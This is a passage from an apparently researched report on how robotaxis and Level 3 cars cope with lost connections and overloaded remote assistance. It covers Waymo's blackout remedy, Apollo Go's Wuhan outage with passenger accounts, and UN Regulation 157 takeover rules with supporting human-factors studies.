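Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request remote assistance less often, rather than to hire more assistants. By the end of January it had set up an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can then mark a region as blacked out, and Waymo's cars there receive this information. Jain said at the March hearing that cars in a marked region do not need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). They treat the intersection as a four-way stop, proceeding when it is their turn.

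Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* quotes Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas describing a broader change. She said that where the extra caution is no longer appropriate, the car should "sort of trust its opinion and proceed", even if remote assistance has not responded. The car may therefore still ask for assistance, whereas the cars Jain described do not ask at all. Neither said how long a car would wait.

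Even a modest reduction in requests can prevent a backlog. In the illustration, removing 30% of the 200 requests a minute would leave 140, which the staff can handle.

With information about the blackout, the car can also rely more on its own sensors. Suppose its cameras fail to see a lit signal once in 1,000 approaches, and on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark. In 10,000 approaches, the car would wrongly identify about ten signals as dark and correctly identify one, so it makes sense to ask a human. In a district where nine signals in ten are dark, it would correctly identify about 9,000 and get one wrong, so a human's confirmation would add almost nothing.

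The car must still judge whether the intersection is safe to enter, and a blackout makes that harder because drivers disagree about whose turn it is and pedestrians have no signal either. Waymo noted that police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections that day. An assistant watching the video might notice an officer whom the software has missed. But assistants also make mistakes, as in the school bus case in Senator Markey's report.

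The remedy suits cases where the link works but nobody answers, and is less certain to help when the link is lost. A car that loses its connection after entering the district may never learn that Waymo has marked the region. It would then stop at a dark traffic light and wait for permission that cannot arrive, unless its own software can recognize the outage, for example after passing several dark lights in a row. The same problem would occur if a server failure prevented Waymo from sending the mark. Drutchas's rule could cover both cases if the car can identify an outage without being told.

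### The floods and freeway closures of 2026

The recalls and restrictions of the following months did not involve a comparable blackout, so they do not test the remedy directly. Their timing does not show that the remedy caused them either, because Waymo's cars had also wrongly gone ahead before the blackout. Ten days before it, Waymo filed the recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The later events do show where letting a car act on its own decisions would be dangerous or irrelevant.

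Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Mayor Lurie counted at least five Waymo cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger said her car stopped in a flooded intersection and stayed there for half an hour while staff tried and failed to move it remotely, before they finally got it into the right-hand lane. It is unclear from her account whether staff steered the car or suggested a path.

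A rule to carry on without an answer would be risky here, because a car that misjudges the depth of the water may lose control. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars over that problem in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. A car can avoid both driving into the water and stopping in an intersection beside it only if it recognizes the flood early enough to turn off or park.

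The company can also keep its cars away from the water by suspending service. On November 23, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms and after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is close to the early suspension Koopman had wanted in the blackout. It was easier to arrange because storms, unlike substation fires, are forecast.

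The freeway incidents had a different cause. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

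According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, cars had entered freeway construction zones at speed because the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the zone. A car sends a confirmation request only when its software detects a doubt, so a car that does not recognize a closure would not request help, even from a well-staffed remote center.

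On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes when it announced the recalls. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the filings by the car blog AutoSpies, reports 11 such incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury.

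The hand-signal recall is more relevant to blackouts. On May 8, 2026, according to the same summary, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

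A car that is no longer waiting for remote assistance could make the same error at a dark intersection. Treating the signal as a four-way stop is correct only while nobody is directing traffic. Once an officer has signaled the car to stop, it has to retain that instruction even when its sensors no longer detect the officer.

### Moving a car when nobody answers

According to the city's filing, firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they use the car's exterior speaker and microphone to talk to the company, whose staff may be able to move the car remotely. If the staff cannot, the firefighters may take control of the car and drive it out of the way.

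Some of these steps do not work without remote help. Hand signals need no connection, but the ADS must understand them. The speaker and microphone need a connection and an available employee. Firefighters can call the hotline from their own phone or radio even if the car has no signal, but on December 20 the hotline was as overloaded as the system handling the cars' own requests. If these steps fail, the remaining options are to drive the car manually or have it towed.

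The city's filing does not specify whether an employee must release the controls before a firefighter can drive. If so, a lost connection or a full queue could also prevent the firefighter from moving the car. Some crews did manage to drive the cars during the blackout, including the crew at the substation, but this took time they needed for the fire. Carroll complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed at the hearing that they do too much of the work of removing stopped cars.

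Answering first responders faster would avoid some of this work. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect them to a human within 30 seconds. Keeping the cars away would also help, and the fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to that in March. Like the blackout mark, these messages would reach only cars that still have a network connection.

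When the link is lost or the staff are overloaded, the dependable solution is a release that people can operate at the car. The crew of the delayed ambulance could not get past the stopped car, and 27 minutes after the first call, city staff were still asking when a Waymo field team would arrive. With a local release and the training to use it, the crew could have moved the car themselves. It is difficult to keep everyone else from using such a release, because a button that anybody can press invites theft, and a key or code helps only if the first crew on the scene has it.

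## Passengers in stopped robotaxis: Wuhan, March 2026

Passengers in a stopped robotaxi have to decide whether to stay inside. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, and their passengers had trouble reaching anyone at the company.

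Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. According to TechNode (2026), cars stood in fast lanes and in the center of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Carscoops (2026) later put the number at about 200. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

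### The evening from the back seat

One passenger told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that the ride was jerky from the start. The car turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a request to stay inside with the seat belt fastened, because the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button in the ceiling. An employee answered within 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. The door button worked, and the passenger walked away. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reproduces this account.

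Passengers on the expressways had a much longer wait. Luka, a 26-year-old livestreamer, told Bloomberg that his car stopped about 15 minutes into the trip. He needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car (Insurance Journal, 2026). He waited for an hour, could not get out safely because of the traffic, and called the police. They arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could leave it.

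A robotaxi carrying a passenger named Lu stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that Lu told Chinese media he could not reach anyone with the SOS button and that calls from the back-seat screen cut off automatically. About half an hour after the stop, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. At around 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu still did not dare to get out, because he did not know where he could walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

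In another car, a passenger named Zhou repeatedly received a warning that the vehicle had a problem and that she should not open the door. The car drove on for more than ten minutes before it stopped on an elevated road. No Apollo Go employee came, and a passing traffic officer helped her leave. She still had to pay the full fare.

A woman traveling with two friends told Wired that their car stopped four or five times before it finally stopped in front of an intersection, where the screens displayed a message to stay in the car until an employee came online. They were stuck for about 90 minutes, according to TechRadar (2026). Another passenger, quoted in Information Age (2026), started calling at 9 p.m. and eventually reached several employees, who each said a specialist was on the way. After 10:30 p.m., the passenger was still on an overpass, and Apollo Go had canceled the order.

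### Doors that opened and passengers who were trapped

The police wrote that passengers had been able to leave the cars safely, while local media reported that some were trapped for nearly two hours. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the traffic on the ring roads trapped passengers even if their doors opened. The traffic officer quoted by Reuters said that people could open the doors, but some hesitated because of the heavy traffic and called the police. Lu likewise told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that he could have opened his door but chose not to.

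The sources also disagree about what the "nearly two hours" covers. According to HK01, Lu waited that long before his car moved to the shoulder at about 10 p.m., which would mean that it stopped almost an hour before the first report to the police. Wang applies the figure to Lu's whole trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes. A stop at around 9 p.m. and a rescue at around 11 p.m. fit the other known times better.

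Accounts of the SOS button differ more sharply. The passenger who spoke to Red Star News got an answer in seconds, but 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who dialed the official hotline more than 20 times after the system cut off several emergency calls. Lu called the button useless while he was in the middle of the road, but he also told Jiemian that the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. The button probably worked for some people at some moments, depending on how many others were calling.

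Repeated calls would have made a shortage of staff worse. If 100 passengers each redial every two minutes, the hotline receives

100 ÷ 2 = 50 calls a minute,

or 1,500 in half an hour, although only 100 people need help. A system that cuts callers off also makes them start again each time. It would be better to keep each caller's place and call back, starting with the cars in the most dangerous positions.

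The employees who did answer may not have known much more than the passengers. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one customer service representative said they could look into a problem only if given a vehicle number, and claimed not to know of any wider malfunction.

### What stopped the cars

Police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause, which could mean a lost connection, a failed server or a software bug. The day after the event, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. That does point to a common cause, but a faulty software update or a mistaken command could have the same effect.

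In April, NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* reported, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, that preliminary findings blamed Baidu engineers for ordering moving cars to stop on the spot and collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to a single unnamed source. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), instead states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with the company's cloud computers, but it gives no source.

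If the report about the engineers is right, the cars were still connected when the stoppage began, and they carried out a harmful instruction from their own company. In that case, more reliable radio or servers would not have prevented it. US robotaxi companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice from remote staff. Orders to stop need the same check, so that a car in the middle lane of an expressway looks for a shoulder before stopping.

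The passengers' accounts narrow the possibilities only a little. Several passengers reached the hotline or the police on their phones, so the public mobile network had not failed across the city. At least one SOS call also connected, so that car could exchange messages at that moment. But a server that handles driving can fail while the one that handles calls keeps working. The jerky ride and the repeated stops before the final one might fit an unreliable connection or a stop order sent several times, but they do not look like the result of a single order.

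It is also unclear why the cars stayed in their lanes. Tech Brew noted that robotaxis generally pull over when something goes wrong. Lu's car eventually drove to the shoulder, so it was physically able to by then. Baidu has not published the logs needed to determine whether the car lacked permission earlier or part of its software was not working.

### The review and the return to service

After a meeting with the public security and transport ministries, China's industry ministry announced on April 14 that local governments must inspect their road tests of connected vehicles and strengthen safety oversight, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that regulators had also stopped issuing licenses, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to other cities (The Straits Times, *China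 suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running, while Baidu's service in Wuhan remained suspended.

The review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By the beginning of August, passengers could order rides in three districts. According to FintecDaily, the reopened areas were mostly suburban and excluded the busiest shopping districts and main roads.

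NOWnews had reported that the final investigation report would be ready by the end of May. In late July, Bloomberg wrote that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and in September FintecDaily still found no public explanation from the company. Regulators may know what went wrong and may have made sure that Baidu fixed it, but passengers and other cities cannot check. The authorities have also been working on new rules, including a draft national standard that requires an ADS to handle unstable communication or a failure of remote assistance on board.

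### A promise of five minutes

A five-minute arrival time would have been hard to keep even if only one car had stopped. FintecDaily gives Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan as 3,000 km². A crew that averages 30 km/h covers 2.5 km in five minutes, so even on perfectly straight roads it can serve an area of at most

π × 2.5² ≈ 20 km².

To reach every point in the city within five minutes, Baidu would need at least 150 crews, spread evenly and ready to leave at any time. Fewer would be enough if its cars were concentrated in a few districts, but with 100 cars stopped at once, each crew would have had to deal with several.

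The message was therefore probably a standard text rather than an estimate for that car. The car could not have checked the estimate on its own in any case. It can measure how long it has been standing, and an automatic receipt would show that its call for help has arrived, but only the company can report whether an employee has set out and how far away that employee is.

Even without an arrival time, an honest message on the screen could help passengers by showing when the car stopped, whether the company has acknowledged the call, and when to stop waiting and phone the police. Luka waited an hour before phoning them. If a car on an expressway has received no acknowledgment after two minutes, there is little reason for its passengers to wait longer.

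### Staying in or getting out

A wrong arrival time matters because the better choice depends on how long the wait will be. Suppose that crossing the lanes to the barrier carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury, and each minute in the stopped car a chance of 1 in 50,000. Over five minutes, the risk of staying is

5 ÷ 50,000 = 1 in 10,000,

so the passenger should stay. Over two hours it is

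120 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1 in 400,

and crossing would have been the safer choice. The two risks are equal at 50 minutes. A passenger who hears "five minutes" again and again makes the right decision each time on the information available, and ends up taking the risk of the full two hours.

Real passengers cannot look up these probabilities, and they are still in danger after they reach the barrier. Ring roads are mostly elevated expressways with no sidewalk, which was a problem for Lu even on the shoulder. Staying in the car was not safe either, as the rear-end collisions show. On such a road, it is usually best for the police to stop or divert traffic before passengers get out. This is another reason to call them early, although 100 simultaneous calls would strain a police force too.

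Apollo Go's staff gave passengers different advice that evening. They asked Luka to stay in his car but let the passenger who spoke to Red Star News get out. Both answers may have been right, since Luka was on an expressway and the other car had just turned a corner, perhaps on an ordinary street. But the second passenger had seen an on-screen message to stay inside, which gave no reason for the advice and no condition under which it would change.

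Even without a connection, the car has much of the information it needs to give passengers better advice. Its map and position show whether it is on an elevated expressway or a side street, and its sensors can detect a curb beside the door or a truck approaching in the next lane. Depending on where it has stopped, it could advise passengers to leave on the right-hand side or to keep their belts on. The wording would need testing with real passengers.

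Staying inside is also the wrong default when the danger is in the car itself. Reuters noted in its Wuhan report that a Pony AI car had earlier caught fire in Beijing and that an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger had fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing. Nobody was hurt in either case. A passenger in a burning car must be able to get out at once, whatever the screen shows and whether or not anyone answers.

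### What passengers can do without the company

Each form of help available to Apollo Go's passengers depended on different equipment and people. The table compares what each form required with what passengers experienced in Wuhan.

| Option | What it requires | Experience in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | A working latch; no connection | It worked, but many passengers considered it too dangerous to get out |
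| Press the SOS button | The car's connection and a free employee | An answer within seconds for one passenger; others could not get through |
| Call from the back-seat screen | The same | Lu's calls cut off automatically |
| Phone the company | The passenger's own signal and a free employee | About 30 minutes of repeated calls for Luka |
| Phone the police | The passenger's own signal and a free officer | Police got Luka and Lu out |

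The SOS button and the screen both connect passengers to Baidu over the car's own connection. Phoning the hotline avoids the car's modem but leads to the same queue. Only the call to the police was independent of Baidu. The SOS button could be more useful if it called the public emergency number when no employee answered within, say, 30 seconds. That would work even if staff were overloaded or the company's server had failed, as long as the car still had a phone signal.

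The Wuhan incident does not show whether the doors open without electricity. Many of the cars still had power, since their hazard lights were flashing, and the Red Star passenger released the door with a button. If the button operates an electric latch, it will not work when the battery is dead. Passengers then need a mechanical release that they can find in the dark, in a car they have never seen before.

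Tesla's staff can unlock the doors remotely, but this is no substitute for an inside handle because it needs a network connection. A company that can lock the doors remotely must also make sure that the lock never prevents the inside handle from opening the door.

A passenger's request to stop is most useful before the car gets into trouble. Zhou had more than ten minutes of warnings before her car stopped on the elevated road, and the group that spoke to Wired went through several stops. A button that made the car pull over at the next safe place might have let them get out on an ordinary street. Such a button needs no connection if its signal goes straight to the onboard computer. A request made in a phone app may travel through the company's server, in which case a dead phone, a failed server or a lost connection can block it.

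The ADS must also be able to pull over without remote staff, as Zoox says its vehicles can. If the car can no longer steer or find the shoulder, a passenger may only be able to choose between stopping in the lane and not stopping. A button that only applies the brakes could put the passenger in the same position as Lu. The button should therefore request a safe stop, and the car should display where it will stop so that the passenger knows to stay seated until then.

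## When an occupant can drive: takeover requests in Level 3 cars

A Level 3 car has a fallback-ready user in the driver's seat, unlike the robotaxis in Wuhan, whose passengers were not expected to drive. The takeover request goes straight from the dashboard to that person, so a lost connection, a server failure or a shortage of remote staff cannot stop it. The driver may still fail to respond if they are asleep, absorbed in a film or slow to understand the traffic.

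The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for this exchange. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h, but only those that can change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver may exceed 60 km/h. Four later supplements cover matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to the takeover times. A fifth supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the UN's new general regulation on automated driving.

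### What drivers can buy in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, and sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the German version worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on approved freeways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. The facelifted S-Class and EQS no longer offer Drive Pilot. Mercedes cited weak demand and high production costs, and its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had come too early. The company is working on a successor for speeds of up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

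BMW has also withdrawn its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. The system cost €5,110 in Germany, worked at up to 60 km/h and did not function in construction zones, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). BMW said demand was too low to make a profit, and the facelifted 7 Series comes without the system. Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system before it reached the market, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

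In China, the industry ministry approved two Level 3 models in December 2025. One may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, and the other at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. Changan makes the Chongqing car. One of its managers said in a People's Daily report carried by AFPBB News in February 2026 that private customers could not yet buy such cars but could book a ride in one. Volkswagen began Level 3 road tests in Hefei in October 2026, and BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

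Private buyers therefore have very few Level 3 cars to choose from. The European manufacturers withdrew for commercial reasons, so their decisions are not evidence that takeover requests are unsafe. But there is little experience of ordinary owners taking over at highway speed, because the automated driving in those manufacturers' cars worked mostly in slow traffic.

### From the request to a standstill

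The UN regulation distinguishes between planned events, which the car knows about in advance, and unplanned ones. The exit where the driver wants to leave the highway is a planned event. The car must issue its takeover request early enough that, if the driver does nothing, it can come to a standstill before the exit. Normally it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a minimal risk maneuver, and it should then aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². If it holds its speed during the wait, the distance it needs is

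*v* × 10 s + *v*² ÷ (2 × 4.0 m/s²).

At 60 km/h the car covers 167 m in ten seconds and needs about 35 m more to stop, roughly 200 m in all. At 130 km/h it covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, 524 m in all. If the car brakes more gently, it has to issue the takeover request earlier.

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a truck. The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects one, but the driver may have less than ten seconds to take over. If the load lands 150 m ahead, a car traveling at 130 km/h would reach it in about four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, and to carry out an emergency maneuver if a collision is imminent, without relying on the driver.

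During the ten seconds, the system continues to drive. It may slow the car but normally must not stop it. The request must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's own displays must end at once. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or short jolts of the brakes.

If the driver still does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and begins the minimal risk maneuver. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes, in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. The driver can still take over while the car slows down. Once it has stopped, the automation switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the next time the car starts.

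The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, whereas Mercedes described ten seconds as the maximum. According to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022), Drive Pilot promptly began an emergency stop if the driver had not taken over within that time, for example because of a medical emergency. Its brakes, steering and power supply had backups so that it could still maneuver after a malfunction.

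The car may skip the ten-second wait after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tire pressure, and may then brake harder than 4.0 m/s². The failure of one sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. If a Level 3 car lost a single lidar, as the Aurora truck did in the Texas test, it would normally have to issue a takeover request immediately and keep driving for ten seconds. After a severe failure, the system may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to return control to the driver safely.

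The regulation does not list a network connection among the conditions for switching the system on. The Chinese pilot cars, however, drive themselves only where the network and satellite positioning are stable, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Losing the connection would presumably be enough to cause a takeover request in these cars, and every driver entering the same gap in coverage could receive one at about the same place.

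### How long drivers take

Researchers have mostly studied takeovers in driving simulators, where a late reaction hurts nobody. In *Take Over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) asked distracted drivers to take control either five or seven seconds before the car would have reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted after about 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for those given seven. The drivers with less time decided faster but generally drove worse.

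People hurry in an emergency, so such experiments can make drivers seem faster than they would be after a routine request. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. They typically took about four and a half seconds, or about six if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car approved under the UN regulation could have begun to stop before the slowest of them had responded. Those drivers may have seen no need to hurry, but a designer still has to plan for them, so the average time is not enough to go on.

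A later meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was just under three seconds. Within individual studies, drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practiced a takeover, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road.

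*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) covers 51 experiments and examines both the speed and the quality of takeovers. Drivers performed worse if they had been doing something else beforehand, particularly if it made the same demands as driving, such as looking and using the hands. The evidence that a shorter warning impairs performance was weak. Extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a more elaborate display will make up for a late request.

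A driver who takes the wheel promptly still needs time to drive normally again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering within the lane after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 km in 40 seconds. The drivers steered more steadily when the switch came at regular, predictable intervals than when it depended on how long they had been looking away. This favors planned takeovers, which the car can announce well in advance.

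Volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen within the hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without an unexpected request. But volunteers may take more risks because they can't get hurt. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes a takeover easier or harder than of how often real owners would fail.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

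To take over safely, a driver has to notice the relevant vehicles, understand what they are doing and predict what they will do next. Psychologists call this situation awareness. Gripping the wheel takes a second or so but does not give the driver this awareness. A driver who looks up from a book sees brake lights ahead at once but may not know that a motorcycle is overtaking on the left. Someone who had been driving would have seen it approaching in the mirror.

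The UN regulation partly addresses the problem. If a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive. It can do so by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head toward the driving task.

That is a much better test than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it measures where people look rather than what they understand. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then failed to react to an obstacle, either another car or a bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed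 while looking at the obstacle.

These people were supervising the car as in Level 2, and they received no takeover request. A request would probably have helped, since it removes any doubt about whether the car will react. But the result shows that a person can look at a hazard with both hands on the wheel and still expect the car to deal with it. After a takeover request, a driver might make a similar mistake about how much the car is still doing. To reduce this risk, the regulation requires a visible signal when the automation switches off. It also prohibits the car from switching automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, although emergency braking stays on.

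### Sleep and phones

Czech law has allowed Level 3 cars since January 2026, and their drivers may read but not sleep, according to Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu*. Thubron reported in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* that Mercedes also ruled out naps. In the Chinese pilot cars, a driver whose eyes stay closed for long receives a takeover request.

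People are often slow and confused for several minutes after waking. A loud alarm can wake a sleeping driver within ten seconds, but the driver may still not be fit to drive at 130 km/h. The car therefore has to detect that the driver is asleep before a takeover becomes necessary.

Under the UN regulation, it must check for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found two within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the driver does not react, a takeover request must follow within 15 seconds, and the minimal risk maneuver can begin ten seconds after that. With each stage at its limit, the time from the last sign of an available driver to the start of the maneuver is

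30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds.

In that time a car covers about 900 m at 60 km/h and 2 km at 130 km/h. The system is still driving, but there may be nobody able to help if something fails. The car responds faster if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, because either action triggers a takeover request directly.

An occupant using a phone is awake and may well pass the availability check, but has to put the phone down or drop it before taking the wheel. The car can stop a film on its own screen as soon as it issues a takeover request, but the rule on ending other activities covers only the car's displays, so a film on a phone keeps playing. Manufacturers could reduce the distraction by linking the phone to the car and showing the request on both screens. This would work without a mobile signal, over a cable or Bluetooth.

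### Deliberate takeover or accidental touch

The person in the driver's seat can also take over without a request, so the car has to distinguish a deliberate takeover from accidental contact, such as a knee against the steering wheel. If the automated system reacts to the slightest touch, it may switch off while the driver is reaching for a bag. But it may resist someone who has seen a danger that its sensors missed if it requires too much force. The United Nations rules deal with each control separately.

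| What the driver does | How the car responds |
|---|---|
| Presses the off switch | Switches off if the action is clearly intentional, for example a long or double press, and the driver has control of the steering |
| Turns the steering wheel | Hands over once the force and duration pass a threshold, which depends partly on whether the driver is attentive |
| Brakes harder than the car | Follows the driver's braking, and switches off if the driver is also holding the wheel |
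| Presses the accelerator | May follow the driver, and switches off if it does and the driver is also holding the wheel |
| Touches a pedal firmly without holding the wheel | Issues a takeover request |
| Uses the turn signal | Issues a takeover request |

Requiring several signs that the driver wants control makes a mistaken handover less likely. Suppose 1 in 50 accidental bumps passes the force threshold, and the driver is looking at the road in 1 in 10 of those cases. A rule that requires both signs would then wrongly hand over control after 1 bump in 500. But the car may respond more slowly to a driver who turns the wheel while looking over their shoulder at a truck. For that reason, the regulation lets the threshold vary instead of requiring the same signs every time.

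During an emergency maneuver, the car may also delay a deliberate takeover until the risk of an imminent collision has passed, so that a startled driver doesn't interrupt the braking. It may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, for example when the driver swerves toward a car in the next lane. Manufacturers may use other rules after a severe failure, but they must declare these rules and an independent technical service must assess them.

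A car is justified in refusing a driver's input only if it has better information about the situation than the driver does. That is plausible when the driver looked up a second ago, but less so when the driver has been watching an officer's hand signals. The car may therefore suppress an input only if the driver's action would cause an imminent collision, not merely because the driver's route or speed differs from the car's plan.

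### Whether to ask the driver

Reporting a problem to a fallback-ready user is useful because this person can act on it. They hold a license, sit at the controls and can see the road. At the end of the operating domain, a driver who takes over can continue the trip, whereas a car that handles the problem alone may have to stop in traffic. The driver may also understand a situation that the software does not recognize, such as an improvised detour.

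Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts they cannot automate. Those people then get less practice but have to step in when conditions are unusually difficult. For example, a Level 3 driver who has been reading for half an hour may have to take over in heavy rain because the sensors no longer work well enough. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, similarly warns regulators in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise such systems.

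The objection is much weaker for a planned takeover on a dry road, with half a kilometer to spare, than for a sudden failure. The UN rules also limit the damage if the driver does nothing, because the car then stops by itself. They offer less protection if the driver responds too soon. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and glances at the road can switch off a system that would have kept the car safely in its lane for eight more seconds. It therefore makes sense for the car to ask the driver early about problems it can foresee. If only a second or two remains, the car should act itself and tell the driver what it is doing.

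A passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no controls, so a takeover request would achieve nothing. For the same reason, it doesn't matter if the passenger's driving skills have declined from lack of practice.

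## What the law requires when the link is lost

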